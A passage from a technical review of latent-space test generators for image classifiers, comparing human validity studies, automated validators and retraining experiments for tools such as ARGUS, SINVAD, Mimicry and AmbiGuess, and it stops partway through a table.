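This sets the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses. An autoencoder that rebuilt every image equally well would also meet the target while accepting nearly everything.

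### 220 people look at the images

Riccio and Tonella ran both validators on images from five generators and asked 220 people about the same images. The generators were DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations. Feature Perturbations changes the activations in the first layers of a GAN and keeps them within the range that occurred in training. Each tool made 100 images for MNIST, 100 for the house numbers in SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which had no suitable model for ImageNet. Every seed was a 5 for the digit tasks and a pizza for ImageNet. The model under test had given every image a different label from its seed's.

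Two Mechanical Turk workers classified each image. For the digits, they chose one of the ten classes or said the image wasn't a digit of the right kind. For ImageNet, they could choose pizza, the model's answer, another real-world object or no real-world object. The researchers discarded images when one worker chose a class and the other chose "invalid". That removed few MNIST digits but about a quarter of the house numbers, and the discarded images may well have included some of the least clear ones.

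In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of the remaining images that people found valid. The second is the percentage of valid images that kept the seed's label. The third, calculated from the first two and the number of remaining images, is roughly how many of the tool's images people confirmed as real mistakes by the model.

| Tool | MNIST (of 100) | SVHN (of 100) | ImageNet (of 20) |
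|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 / 69 | 77 / 79 / 41 | 90 / 94 / 17 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 / 98 | 96 / 50 / 35 | 100 / 95 / 19 |
| SINVAD | 100 / 58 / 56 | 90 / 9 / 6 | 60 / 83 / 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 / 50 | 81 / 46 / 28 | 100 / 100 / 20 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 / 89 | 61 / 9 / 4 | – |

People recognised a house number in 90% of SINVAD's house-number images, but only 9% of those still looked like a 5. Of 100 reported failures, about six were confirmed mistakes. For most of the others, the seed's label was wrong for the generated image, so the model may have been right. The raters in the Mimicry study also rarely saw the seed's class in SINVAD's house numbers.

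Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD does badly on complex images because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generative model's values within their training range. That fits the results on images of house numbers, where Feature Perturbations preserved labels five times as often. On MNIST, though, both tools failed to preserve over 40% of labels, so staying within the training range doesn't keep a 5 from becoming another digit.

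DLFuzz looks best on MNIST because it barely changes the seed, but for the same reason it gives testers almost no new digits. Only half of its SVHN images kept their labels, which is odd for such small changes. Some of the original photographs are blurry or include neighbouring digits, so people might have misread a few of the unaltered seeds too. The study didn't include unaltered seeds, which would have helped to separate damage by the generator from ordinary disagreement between people.

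All the digit seeds were 5s, which can turn into 3s, 6s or 8s fairly easily. Seeds of other digits might keep their labels more or less often than the 5s did. The ImageNet figures come from 20 images per tool, and SINVAD's 83% is five images out of six.

### Validators that do worse than accepting everything

The two validators accepted 84% of the images on average and agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. Because people judged most of the images valid, a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them 88% of the time, averaged the same way over tools and datasets.

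DAIV, the validator of Dola and colleagues, rejected 256 of the images on which the two assessors agreed, but the assessors found only 40 of those invalid. SelfOracle rejected 136, of which they found 29 invalid. Nearly all of these correct rejections were house numbers from DeepJanus, whose black-and-white outlines look nothing like the training photographs. The validators rejected almost all of the DeepJanus house numbers, including 46 that the assessors could read.

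Both validators accepted all 18 of the DeepXplore digits that people found invalid, and rejected at least 60 that people could read. The 18 probably included the nearly blank squares left by DeepXplore's lighting effect, which are easy to reconstruct. On DeepXplore's house numbers, DAIV did no better than chance. People judged 24% of the images it rejected to be invalid, compared with 22% of those it accepted.

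SelfOracle agreed with people more often than DAIV did, mainly because it rejected fewer images. On DLFuzz's digits, DAIV wrongly rejected 59 and SelfOracle none, though this is hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, which gives SelfOracle an acceptance rate of only 85% on these digits. One likely reason for DAIV's extra rejections is that its decoder gives each pixel a spread. The spread is very small for a background pixel that was always black in training, so even faint grey there counts as extremely improbable. SelfOracle only squares the difference between a pixel and its reconstruction, which gives a value close to zero for faint grey on black.

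Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on images with imperceptible noise and giving them information from people about what the images mean. The noise would help with the wrongly rejected digits, but not with images that no longer match their original label. Both validators check only whether an image resembles the training data, and a clear 6 that began as a 5 still resembles it.

### Checking a VAE's images with another VAE

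Validation becomes circular when one VAE generates the images and a similar one checks them. SINVAD's decoder learned to generate digits from the MNIST training set, and the validator's VAE learned to reconstruct digits from the same set. The validator can therefore usually reconstruct what the decoder generates, whether or not a person can read it. If both models represent some region of the latent space badly, the validator is likely to accept images from that region, even though they most need checking.

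People judged 26 of the images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations invalid, but neither validator rejected any of them. Feature Perturbations and the ImageNet version of SINVAD use GANs, so the problem isn't limited to pairs of VAEs. It can arise whenever the generator and the validator learn from the same data. ARGUS, LATTE and the other latent-space generators learn from the model's training data, so this includes any validator trained on that data. A pass rate near 100% from such a validator is therefore weak evidence that these generators' images are valid.

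The evaluation is even more circular when the validator also guides the search. Dola and colleagues added their VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search looked for images that both exposed mistakes and scored well. This produced 5.6 times as many valid images for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN, but the same VAE determined which images counted as valid. Gradient search is very good at finding weaknesses in the network whose score it maximizes, so some of the gain may have come from images that the VAE overrates. The researchers had already trained PixelCNN++ for the same datasets, and using it to check validity would have been a better test.

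### Three generative models in one search

Maryam and colleagues relied on 364 human evaluations instead of automated validators because of Riccio and Tonella's results. They ran one search loop with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes (teddy bears and pizzas). Each generative model supplied 100 seeds per task, and the search used only those that the model under test classified correctly. Two people judged each failure.

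The search ran with two starting step sizes, one ten times the other, and the table covers the larger. The first figure is the percentage of reported failures that both people found valid, the second is the percentage of those that kept the seed's label, and the last is the number of confirmed mistakes out of all reported failures.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74 / 49 / 36 of 99 | 70 / 63 / 42 of 96 | 40 / 34 / 12 of 87 |
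| SVHN | 39 / 31 / 8 of 66 | 36 / 50 / 15 of 83 | 23 / 18 / 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 / 33 / 4 of 39 | 32 / 23 / 5 of 69 | 62 / 69 / 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 100 / 64 / 9 of 14 | 84 / 32 / 23 of 85 | 94 / 56 / 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas | 80 / 75 / 15 of 25 | 87 / 51 / 44 of 99 | 100 / 86 / 63 of 73 |

Across both step sizes, people confirmed 634 of the 1,819 reported failures, or 35%. This figure may be slightly too low because it counts images on which the two people disagreed as unconfirmed, whereas Riccio and Tonella left such images out. A tester who trusted the seed's label would still have been wrong in a large share of cases. The GAN's rate on MNIST, 44%, happens to equal the rate for the untruncated images in the truncation study. ARGUS has no comparable figure because its ten raters never said what an image showed.

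Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that the larger step harms validity or label preservation. Across all tasks, 38% of the failures were confirmed at the smaller step and 33% at the larger one. The two settings also differed less than they sound, because the search doubles its step after any round without improvement, so a run that began with small steps could end up taking large ones.

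### Why the diffusion model did better on photographs

The VAE's main problem on ImageNet was producing usable seeds. The search has to start from an image that the model under test classifies correctly, and the VAE's images were so poor that only 14 of 100 teddy bears and 25 of 100 pizzas qualified. Failures found from those seeds often kept their label, so the VAE's percentages look respectable even though its counts are small. The diffusion model produced 87 usable teddy bears and 73 usable pizzas. The GAN produced 99 usable pizzas, but roughly half of its valid failures no longer looked like pizzas to people.

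The diffusion model also had advantages that had little to do with its architecture. Maryam and colleagues couldn't feasibly train one from scratch, so they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which had already learned from a very large collection of captioned pictures. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned it on teddy bears and pizzas separately, while the GAN and the VAE had to cover all 1,000 classes. The diffusion model also received a text prompt describing what to draw. The GAN received the class as an input, but the VAE received no class information. The results are a good reason to use a pre-trained diffusion model for photographs, but they don't show that diffusion would do best if all three models had the same training data and class information.

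Stable Diffusion's training may also explain the poor results on MNIST. The model had learned from colour pictures and had to adapt to small grey digits, which Maryam and colleagues say have too little detail for it to exploit. They also weakened the prompt's influence during the search to allow more variety, which may have let some images drift from their class.

Maryam and colleagues claim that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10. Their counts are 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, a difference of 32 but a ratio of about seven.

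The better pictures take far more computing time to generate. An ImageNet picture took 1,946 milliseconds with the diffusion model, 21 with the GAN and 12 with the VAE. At 25 pictures per round and each model's average number of rounds for pizzas, generating the pictures needed to find one failure would take about 10 minutes with the diffusion model, 25 seconds with the GAN and one second with the VAE, if the pictures were generated one at a time. The diffusion model took the least time to train, with only 30 minutes of fine-tuning, compared with 42 hours of training for the VAE and 15 days for the GAN.

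For pizzas, a person would have to check an average of 2.3 of the GAN's failures to find one confirmed mistake, compared with 1.2 of the diffusion model's. That difference alone seldom justifies 10 minutes of computing per image. The case for the diffusion model is stronger on CIFAR-10, where a person would have to check about 14 of the GAN's failures to find one confirmed mistake, but only 2.4 of the diffusion model's.

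### Images with no single right answer

The raters in these studies had to choose one class, but some images belong to two. Weiss and colleagues use a tool called AmbiGuess to make such images for testing supervisors, which are programs that run beside a classifier and warn when it is likely to be wrong.

AmbiGuess trains an autoencoder on two classes, using a discriminator to keep their codes in two separate clusters, and decodes images from the gap between the clusters. In the paper's example, each code is a pair of numbers, and the clusters are centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. Few real images have codes near (0, 0), so an image decoded from there should combine features of both classes.

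The discriminator also labels the new pictures, by estimating how likely a code is under each class. With equal clusters like these, and $x$ as the first number in the code, the probability of the left-hand class works out to

$$p(\text{left} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{6x}}.$$

It is 0.5 at $x = 0$ and 0.86 at $x = -0.3$. AmbiGuess keeps a picture for the test set only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, such as 0.6 and 0.4. It favours regions where a small change in the code alters the picture a lot, which makes the set more varied.

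To check the images, Weiss and colleagues trained four types of classifier on a mix of ordinary and ambiguous digits, then tested them on new ambiguous digits. The classifiers' first choice matched the more probable class only 53% of the time, but their top two choices were the intended pair 95% of the time, which is how a well-trained classifier should behave when two answers are possible.

The researchers reviewed 300 images per dataset themselves and list a study with outside raters as future work. They judged only a few of the digits to be clearly unambiguous or invalid. One digit, meant to be half 0 and half 1, was a plain 0 with a barely visible line inside. The clothing images were mostly one item laid over another, since no real object is halfway between a shoe and a bag. ARGUS pairs every seed with anchors from all the other classes, so many of its pairs probably have no realistic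 midpoint either.

An autoencoder is not much use for filtering out ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues measured how often a supervisor gives a random ambiguous image a higher warning score than a random ordinary one, where guessing would score 0.5. An autoencoder scored 0.62 on digits and 0.53 on clothes, while entropy, calculated from the classifier's own confidences, scored 0.97 and 0.92. The training data included ambiguous images, which partly explains the autoencoder's poor result. One trained only on ordinary digits might do better.

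Discarding every image for which the model under test makes a high-entropy prediction would be risky, though. This would remove ambiguous digits, but also clear digits that the model has trouble classifying, and these include real faults. Filtering by the entropy of a different, stronger classifier would be safer.

### How close this is to ARGUS

AmbiGuess and ARGUS both decode points between the codes of two classes, but their latent discriminators have opposite purposes. AmbiGuess uses its discriminator to keep real codes out of the region between the classes, so that samples from there are unusual, while ARGUS uses its own to make mixed codes resemble real ones. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* warns that mixing classes "might generate ambiguous or indistinct representations" and relies on this discriminator to prevent it.

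ARGUS also stops well short of the midpoint between seed and anchor. In the two-cluster example, moving from the centre of one cluster towards the centre of the other with $\lambda = 0.3$ gives $x = -1.2$, where the probability of the seed's class is above 99.9% under the formula. ARGUS's images would hardly ever be ambiguous if its clusters were separated by the wide gap that AmbiGuess creates, but ARGUS does nothing to create one. Its seeds and anchors also needn't lie at the centre of their class, so a narrow 4 that already resembles a 9 may need only a small move to become ambiguous.

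If many of the images are ambiguous, a high error rate reveals little about the model. Classifiers trained on similar images still had an error rate of 47% on AmbiGuess's digits, close to the 43.8% that ARGUS reports for LeNet5 at $\lambda = 0.3$. The two figures come from different images and models, so their similarity proves nothing about ARGUS, but AmbiGuess's result shows that a set of images can produce such a rate without exposing a fault.

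Ambiguous images can expose real mistakes if the oracle accepts two right answers. Weiss and colleagues also tested classifiers trained only on ordinary digits, as most models under test are. The two intended classes were these classifiers' top two predictions for only 32% of the ambiguous digits. A model that answers "7" to a picture that is part 4 and part 9 is wrong whichever digit a person sees. The classes of the seed and the anchor are both known in ARGUS and LATTE, so these tools could separately report failures in which the model chose neither. That count would miss some real mistakes and wrongly include a few cases where the path crossed a third class, but it wouldn't penalise a model for recognising the anchor.

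## Does retraining on generated inputs make a model more robust?

Developers usually try to fix the failures a test generator finds by adding the generated inputs to the training set and continuing to train the network. Papers on test generation often end with such an experiment and report that the network got better. "Better" can refer to at least three outcomes, and a network can improve on one without improving on the others.

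Retraining on generated inputs can affect ordinary accuracy, same-generator accuracy and wider robustness differently. Ordinary accuracy is measured on test images from the same source as the training data. Same-generator accuracy is measured on new images from the generator that supplied the extra training images. Wider robustness covers attacks that the network never trained on and natural shifts such as a different camera or different handwriting. For example, a digit classifier that trains on blurred digits will probably get better at reading blurred digits, but it may do no better on clean ones and may still fail on digits with faint noise.

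### ARGUS's retraining experiment

The experiment in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* measured only ordinary accuracy. For each value of $\lambda$, the researchers generated 1,000 images from the training set, spread evenly over the classes, added them to it, and fine-tuned each network for ten epochs (passes through the data). As a control, they moved 1,000 real images from the test set to the training set and retrained with the same settings.

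| Added images | LeNet5 (MNIST) | ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet50, top-1 (ImageNet) | ResNet50, top-5 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 98.12% | 85.24% | 75.52% | 94.28% |
| 1,000 real images | 98.21% | 85.72% | 75.79% | 94.72% |
| ARGUS, λ = 0.1 | 98.43% | 86.29% | 75.93% | 94.39% |
| ARGUS, λ = 0.2 | 99.28% | 87.46% | 76.21% | 95.29% |
| ARGUS, λ = 0.3 | 99.18% | 88.02% | 76.47% | 95.73% |

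(Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five most likely.)

The control is the best part of the design because it had the same extra training and the same number of extra images. It gained less than half a percentage point on every measure, so neither ten more epochs nor a slightly larger training set explains most of ARGUS's gains at 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.1 the advantage is small, and on ImageNet top-5 the control did better.

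The gain on MNIST is surprisingly large. LeNet5's errors fell from 188 to 72 in 10,000 after retraining with added images that made up only 1.6% of the enlarged training set. But this LeNet5 was a weak starting point, with 98.12% accuracy before retraining, while the LeNet-5 in the LATTE experiments reached 98.67% without any such retraining.

The problem is worse for ResNet18. The ResNet18 in the LATTE experiments scored 88.31% without retraining, which is higher than the 88.02% that ARGUS reached with its best retraining. A well-trained ResNet18 normally gets well over 90% on CIFAR-10. ARGUS's images may have made up for inadequate initial training, and a gain of almost three points from 85% doesn't show that a network at 95% would gain anything.

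On ImageNet, the gains and the test set are too small to support a strong conclusion. The experiment used 50 classes, and ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the test set presumably held 2,500 images. The best top-1 gain, 0.95 points, would then be about 24 images. Moving 1,000 images to the training set would have left only 1,500 for testing the control. A score of 75.79% on 1,500 images has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is larger than ARGUS's 0.68-point lead over the control. As with the error rates, the paper doesn't report how much the three runs varied.

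The control images are also easier than ARGUS's images. ResNet18 mislabels about 15% of real test images, compared with 48% of ARGUS's images at $\lambda = 0.3$, so it could learn little from roughly 850 of the 1,000 control images. A control made of real images that the network mislabels would show whether interpolation matters or whether any hard examples would work as well.

### How hard examples help and wrong labels hurt

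There is a simple reason why 1,000 images among 60,000 could make a difference. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the network's confidence in the labelled class. The pull on the network's score $s_k$ for class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the network gives an easy 4 a confidence of 0.99. The pull on its "4" score is then $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$. For a generated 4 on which the confidence is only 0.04, the pull is −0.96, which is 96 times as strong. Most of the ordinary training images have almost no influence by this stage, so a small number of hard ones can move the network a long way.

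The same arithmetic applies to a mislabelled image. Suppose a seed image of a 4 has been changed into a 9 but is still labelled "4". A network that correctly gives "4" a probability of only 0.04 gets the same strong pull, but in the wrong direction. If half of the 1,000 added images were like this, they would make up less than 1% of the training set, but at the start of fine-tuning their pulls would add up to as much as those of 48,000 easy images. The damage should be smaller than that suggests, because the pulls don't all point the same way, and real 9s produce opposing pulls once the network begins to misclassify them.

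The ARGUS paper doesn't state which label the added images received. They almost certainly received the seed's label, since the researchers treat that label as correct when computing the error rate and count 100 added images "per class" for the digits. In the studies where people named what they saw, a large share of the failures from other generators no longer showed the seed's class. ARGUS's gain in accuracy is only weak evidence that its own labels were mostly right, because the network still had 60,000 correctly labelled digits to learn from.

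Keeping the seed's label is reasonable in principle. ARGUS moves 4s towards 9s and 9s towards 4s. At $\lambda = 0.3$, a network satisfies both sets of labels if it switches from "4" to "9" anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 of the way along the path, which keeps the decision boundary away from real images of either class. The labels cause errors when an image changes class early. For example, if a narrow 4 has become a 9 by 0.2, they push the boundary past the point where the digit really changes, and the network learns to label some 9s as 4s. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the scheme would fail completely because the same mixed code would appear once with each label.

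### Mixup, which mixes the labels too

Mixup is a common training technique that averages two training images, pixel by pixel, and averages their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{seed}} + \lambda\,x_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = (1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{seed}} + \lambda\,y_{\text{anchor}}.$$

Mixup draws new pairs of training images and a new $\lambda$ for every batch. Manifold mixup does the same but mixes the activations in a randomly chosen layer of the classifier, so the mixture is never turned into an image. ARGUS decodes its mixtures into images and adds a fixed set of them to the training data, apparently with one label each.

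When mixup blends a 4 with 30% of a 9, it labels the result 0.7 "4" and 0.3 "9". The loss is lowest when the network's confidences match those shares, so training makes the network less confident on inputs between classes. ARGUS uses only the seed's label, "4". The loss is then lowest when the network is certain of "4", however much of the 9 is visible, so training keeps the network confident on these inputs.

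Mixed labels would only partly protect ARGUS from pictures that change class. For the decoded image that has become a 9, where the network's confidence in "4" is 0.04, a mixed label would change the pull on the "4" score from −0.96 to $0.04 - 0.7 = -0.66$, which is about a third weaker but still in the wrong direction. This is because $\lambda$ describes the mixture in the code, and ARGUS's codebook can make the decoded picture change abruptly. In a pixel average at 0.3, by contrast, the anchor has a weight of exactly 30% in the picture itself. The safest label for a decoded mixture would come from people, or at least from a strong classifier other than the one being retrained.

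Mixup also casts doubt on the need for realism. Training on its images often improves accuracy even though they look like double exposures, and it adds little computation because it needs no generative model. The ARGUS experiment includes neither mixup nor manifold mixup, so it can't show that retraining benefits from realistic mixtures in particular.

### Training on images that stay on the manifold

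Several years before ARGUS, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, explained well why ordinary accuracy and robustness to attacks do not always go together. They treat real images as lying in a thin, curved region of the space of all possible pixel grids, called the data manifold. An ordinary attack may change any pixel, so the resulting image can fall outside this region. An on-manifold attack changes a latent code and decodes it, so the result should still look like real data.

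Their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example deals directly with the 4 that turns into a 9. The changed image $\tilde{x}$ must satisfy

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every other class } y',$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of the data. If the image is now more likely to be a 9, it doesn't count, whatever the classifier answers. Nobody can calculate $p$ for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model, a combination of a VAE and a GAN, for each class. A decoder that has only ever seen 4s can draw a bad 4, but it is unlikely to draw a good 9. ARGUS does the opposite when it mixes in another class's code.

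They also built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, and a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), FashionMNIST and CelebA (photographs of faces). They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five for each training set size, to vary accuracy without changing the architecture.

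On FONTS, the ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers looked for the point on the manifold closest to each successful attack image, they almost always found the original test image, which means the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles. They argue that a well-trained network has a loss close to zero on all the real images near the test image $x$, so moving along the manifold hardly changes the loss. The loss must therefore rise fastest in a direction away from the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient moves in that direction.

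This already suggests what training on either kind of image will do. Stutz and colleagues adapted adversarial training, which normally looks for the worst pixel change to each training image and trains on the result, to look for the worst change $\zeta$ to the image's code $z_n$:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{n} \; \max_{\lVert \zeta \rVert_\infty \le \eta} \; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n + \zeta);\, w),\; y_n\big).$$

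Here $w$ is the network's weights, dec is the decoder, and $\eta$ (set to 0.3) is the largest change allowed to any number in the code. Unlike ARGUS's 1,000 fixed images, these images change throughout training because the search always targets the current weights.

On-manifold training lowered the test error considerably on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was still significant on EMNIST but faded on FashionMNIST and CelebA, where the generative models matched the data less well. Replacing the generative model with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and other simple transformations restored the benefit on FashionMNIST, and worked better than choosing the transformations at random. So the gain depends on whether the new images fit the data distribution, and validity matters in retraining as well as in testing.

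As the number of training images rose, networks made fewer errors on the test set and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before. The exception was ordinary adversarial training, which made networks more robust to pixel attacks but less accurate for a given amount of data. On FONTS, it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match normal training. Combining it with on-manifold training gave better accuracy but less robustness than using it alone.

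Stutz and colleagues argue against the view that a network can't be both robust and accurate. They object that a well-known theoretical argument for it lets the attacker change an image's true class. An accurate network must change its answer on such an image, so it counts as fragile by definition. The seed-label oracle penalises accurate classifiers for the same reason.

Later work mostly supports the separation. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tests it on photographs, using StyleGAN as the generative model. On-manifold training again improved ordinary accuracy and robustness to on-manifold attacks. The researchers had to train on changes to both latent codes and pixels to make the model about as robust to pixel attacks as standard adversarial training does, and this combination still improved accuracy on normal images. The setting was unusually favourable because they first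 replaced each ImageNet photograph with the closest image StyleGAN could generate, which guaranteed that the generative model fitted the data. *Manifold attack* (2020) reports that a related method improved both generalisation and adversarial robustness, so the two can sometimes improve together.

If ARGUS's images stay on the manifold and keep their class, Stutz and colleagues would predict the gain in ordinary accuracy from retraining on them. Their results give no reason to expect the retrained networks to resist pixel attacks any better.

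### Retraining on chosen attacks

Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, measured same-generator accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out images made by the same attacks as the retraining images. They ran two standard pixel attacks, FGSM and JSMA, on networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, kept 10% of the attacked images for evaluation, and chose retraining images from the other 90%. Their method trains a small network to imitate the model under test, alters the small network's weights in many ways, and picks the attacked images for which these alterations most readily change its predictions.

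Across 24 combinations of dataset, network, attack and type of alteration, retraining changed accuracy on the evaluation images by between −27.6 and +24.8 percentage points (reading the table's figures as fractions). Rahman and Eisty's selection method beat random selection in 16 of the 24 cases, but random selection had the larger average gain, 11.7 points compared with 8.8. They conclude that their method generally works better than the alternatives.

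The difference comes from three bad results, all for VGG-16 on MNIST with FGSM, where their selection lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points and random selection raised it by 14 to 19. Methods that pick images by the network's low confidence did even worse in some of the clothing experiments, with one losing 38 points. The hardest images may make a poor training set by themselves because they are too alike or because some are hard for anyone to recognise. Rahman and Eisty mention that people can struggle to label attacked images near a decision boundary. This is a reason not to retrain only on the failures that ARGUS and LATTE report, which are the images most likely to have the wrong label.

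The experiment has other limits. Rahman and Eisty used the evaluation images as the validation set during retraining, and they don't report the retrained network's accuracy on ordinary images. They also generated all the attack images against the original network. An attacker would run the attack again on the retrained network, and resisting that is much harder than classifying the old attack images correctly.

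### Retraining on fog, blur and changes of light

The largest recent gains come from *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), whose tool alters images directly instead of changing a latent code. It applies effects such as fog, rain, blur or different brightness to test images that a network classifies correctly, and keeps the altered images that the network gets wrong. Several measures of how much of the network's behaviour the tests exercise can guide this search, including some based on the classifier's own latent representations. The researchers retrained each network on failures found with one measure and tested it on failures found with others.

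| Dataset | Generated failures, before | Generated failures, after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| SVHN | 7.1% | 68.6% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 85.4% |

These numbers look impressive partly because the researchers kept only images that the original network failed on, so its accuracy on them had to start near zero. A second network trained on the same data from different random starting weights would probably classify many of them correctly without training on any generated images. Its score would be a fairer baseline.

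The evaluation images also come from the same effects and the same source photographs as the retraining images. A network trained on a foggy copy of a traffic sign photograph is then tested on a blurred copy of the same photograph, so the evaluation measures same-generator accuracy in its easiest form. Leaving fog out of the retraining set and testing on fog would have given some idea of wider robustness.

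Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.37 points on average. The paper gives the largest drop as 2.35 points in one place and about 3.1 in another. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by more than three points. Every generated image is an altered test image, although Vekariya and colleagues call the test set an independent benchmark because they didn't retrain on it directly. With their preferred way of choosing seeds, the tool used 99.4% of the 7,400 CIFAR-100 test images that the network classified correctly.

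That leak could indirectly raise accuracy. Retraining normally makes a network gain some correct answers and lose others. Here the network trained on altered copies of nearly every image it already got right, so it was less likely to lose those. Any change on the other 2,600 images could only raise its score. ARGUS's retraining experiment avoids this problem by generating its images from the training set.

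The leak also makes the study's most useful comparison harder to interpret. Ordinary accuracy fell by 42.77 points after retraining with an older seed-selection method, which used only about 10% of the CIFAR-100 seeds. Vekariya and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to a few source images. That is surely part of the explanation, but the network retrained with the broader method had also seen far more of the test set. Even so, a drop of that size is a good reason not to retrain on images generated from only a few seeds, such as the ten that ARGUS used in its main experiments.

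### A test that could settle the question

None of these experiments shows whether retraining on interpolated images gives broader robustness. A decisive experiment would start from a strong network, with around 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and retrain copies of it in several ways. Every copy would get the same number of training steps, and every set of added images would be the same size.

| Retraining | What the comparison isolates |
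|---|---|
| No added images | The effect of further training |
| Real images that the network gets wrong | The value of hard examples |
| Reconstructions at λ = 0 | The effect of the autoencoder alone |
| Interpolated images with the seed's label | The effect of moving towards an anchor |
| The same images with labels from people | The cost of wrong labels |
| Mixup and manifold mixup | Whether the mixtures need to look real |
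| Ordinary adversarial training | Whether the attack test can detect robustness |

The reconstructions matter because an autoencoder slightly changes every image it rebuilds, and training on those changes alone might help a network. The reconstructions should come from the same autoencoder as the interpolated images, since ARGUS trains a different one for each $\lambda$. The hard real images should come from training data that the researchers set aside beforehand, so that the test set stays intact.

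Three runs per setting wouldn't be enough. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s$ at 0.3 points, that is 0.24 points for three runs and 0.13 for ten. ARGUS's lead over its control on ImageNet top-1 at $\lambda = 0.1$ was 0.14 points. It would also help to add 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images in turn. As more images are added, any harm from wrong labels should become easier to detect, and the benefit of good images should grow.

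The researchers would then test each retrained network on ordinary images, new interpolated images and images from a different generator, such as Mimicry. The ordinary images would be ones they had not used as seeds or anchors, or to decide when to stop training. People would label the generated images. Because Mimicry tailors its search to a particular model, the researchers would have to run it again on every retrained network.

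The usual choice of attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs only the model's outputs. It also has to be run separately on each network. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 allows each pixel to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, and at that limit a network without adversarial training classifies almost no images correctly. Smaller limits of one or two steps would be more likely to show a modest improvement from retraining.

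Natural shifts are easier to test because the datasets already exist. CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals, and CIFAR-10-C contains the original test images with added noise, blur and weather effects. Retraining on interpolated images has its best chance of showing wider robustness on these datasets, because a generative model might have learned the kinds of changes they contain. The results of Stutz and colleagues suggest that such retraining would do little against AutoAttack unless it also included pixel attacks.

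## How the methods compare on realism, diversity and error rate

SINVAD, CIT4DNN, ARGUS, LATTE and Mimicry all make test images by decoding points in a learned latent space, but their published scores measure different things. The table describes each system as its own researchers ran it, and the SINVAD entry is for the 2020 version.

| | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | ARGUS | LATTE | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
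| Latent space | VAE | VAE | VQ-VAE trained with two discriminators | Plain VQ-VAE | StyleGAN, one code per layer |
| How the code moves | Random noise and recombination | No seed; codes cover combinations of intervals | Fixed share of an anchor's code | Fixed share of an anchor's code | Search for the anchor's share in each layer |
| Queries the model while generating | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
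| Oracle | Changed answer, or two models disagree | Two models disagree | Answer differs from the seed's label | Changed answer, or two models disagree | Near-equal confidence in two classes, which need not be a failure |
| Measure of realism | Inspection by eye | Automatic comparison with sets of real images | Pixel and structural similarity to the seed | Distance from the seed in DINOv2's features | Share of answers that name a class |
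| Measure of diversity | None | Latent combinations covered | Wrong labels per seed | Wrong labels per seed, or pairs of answers | Evenness over rival classes |
| Human check | The researchers' own inspection | The researchers' own inspection | Ten students rated similarity to the seed | None reported | About 20 people per dataset named the classes they saw |

All five generative models learn from the same data as the model under test, and none of the oracles uses a correct label for the new image. The systems differ most in whether the model under test influences the images. SINVAD and Mimicry can search close to one network's decision boundary, but their images are tailored to that network. CIT4DNN also differs from the others because it uses no seeds, so its images cannot drift out of an original class, but they also have no expected label.

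The measures of realism aren't interchangeable, because SINVAD does better on distance from the seed and Mimicry does better when people judge the images. Duan and colleagues found that SINVAD's images stayed closer to their seeds than Mimicry's did on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But when Weissl and colleagues asked people what they saw, they named the seed's class more often for Mimicry's images than for SINVAD's on both datasets. The experiments used different settings, which may explain part of the conflict.

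### Moving further from the seed

In both ARGUS and LATTE, moving a code further raises the error rate and the number of wrong labels, and makes the image less like its seed. Part of the rise in the error rate may come from images that have changed class. Here are invented counts for 100 digits at each of two settings, assuming the model classifies every changed digit correctly.

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
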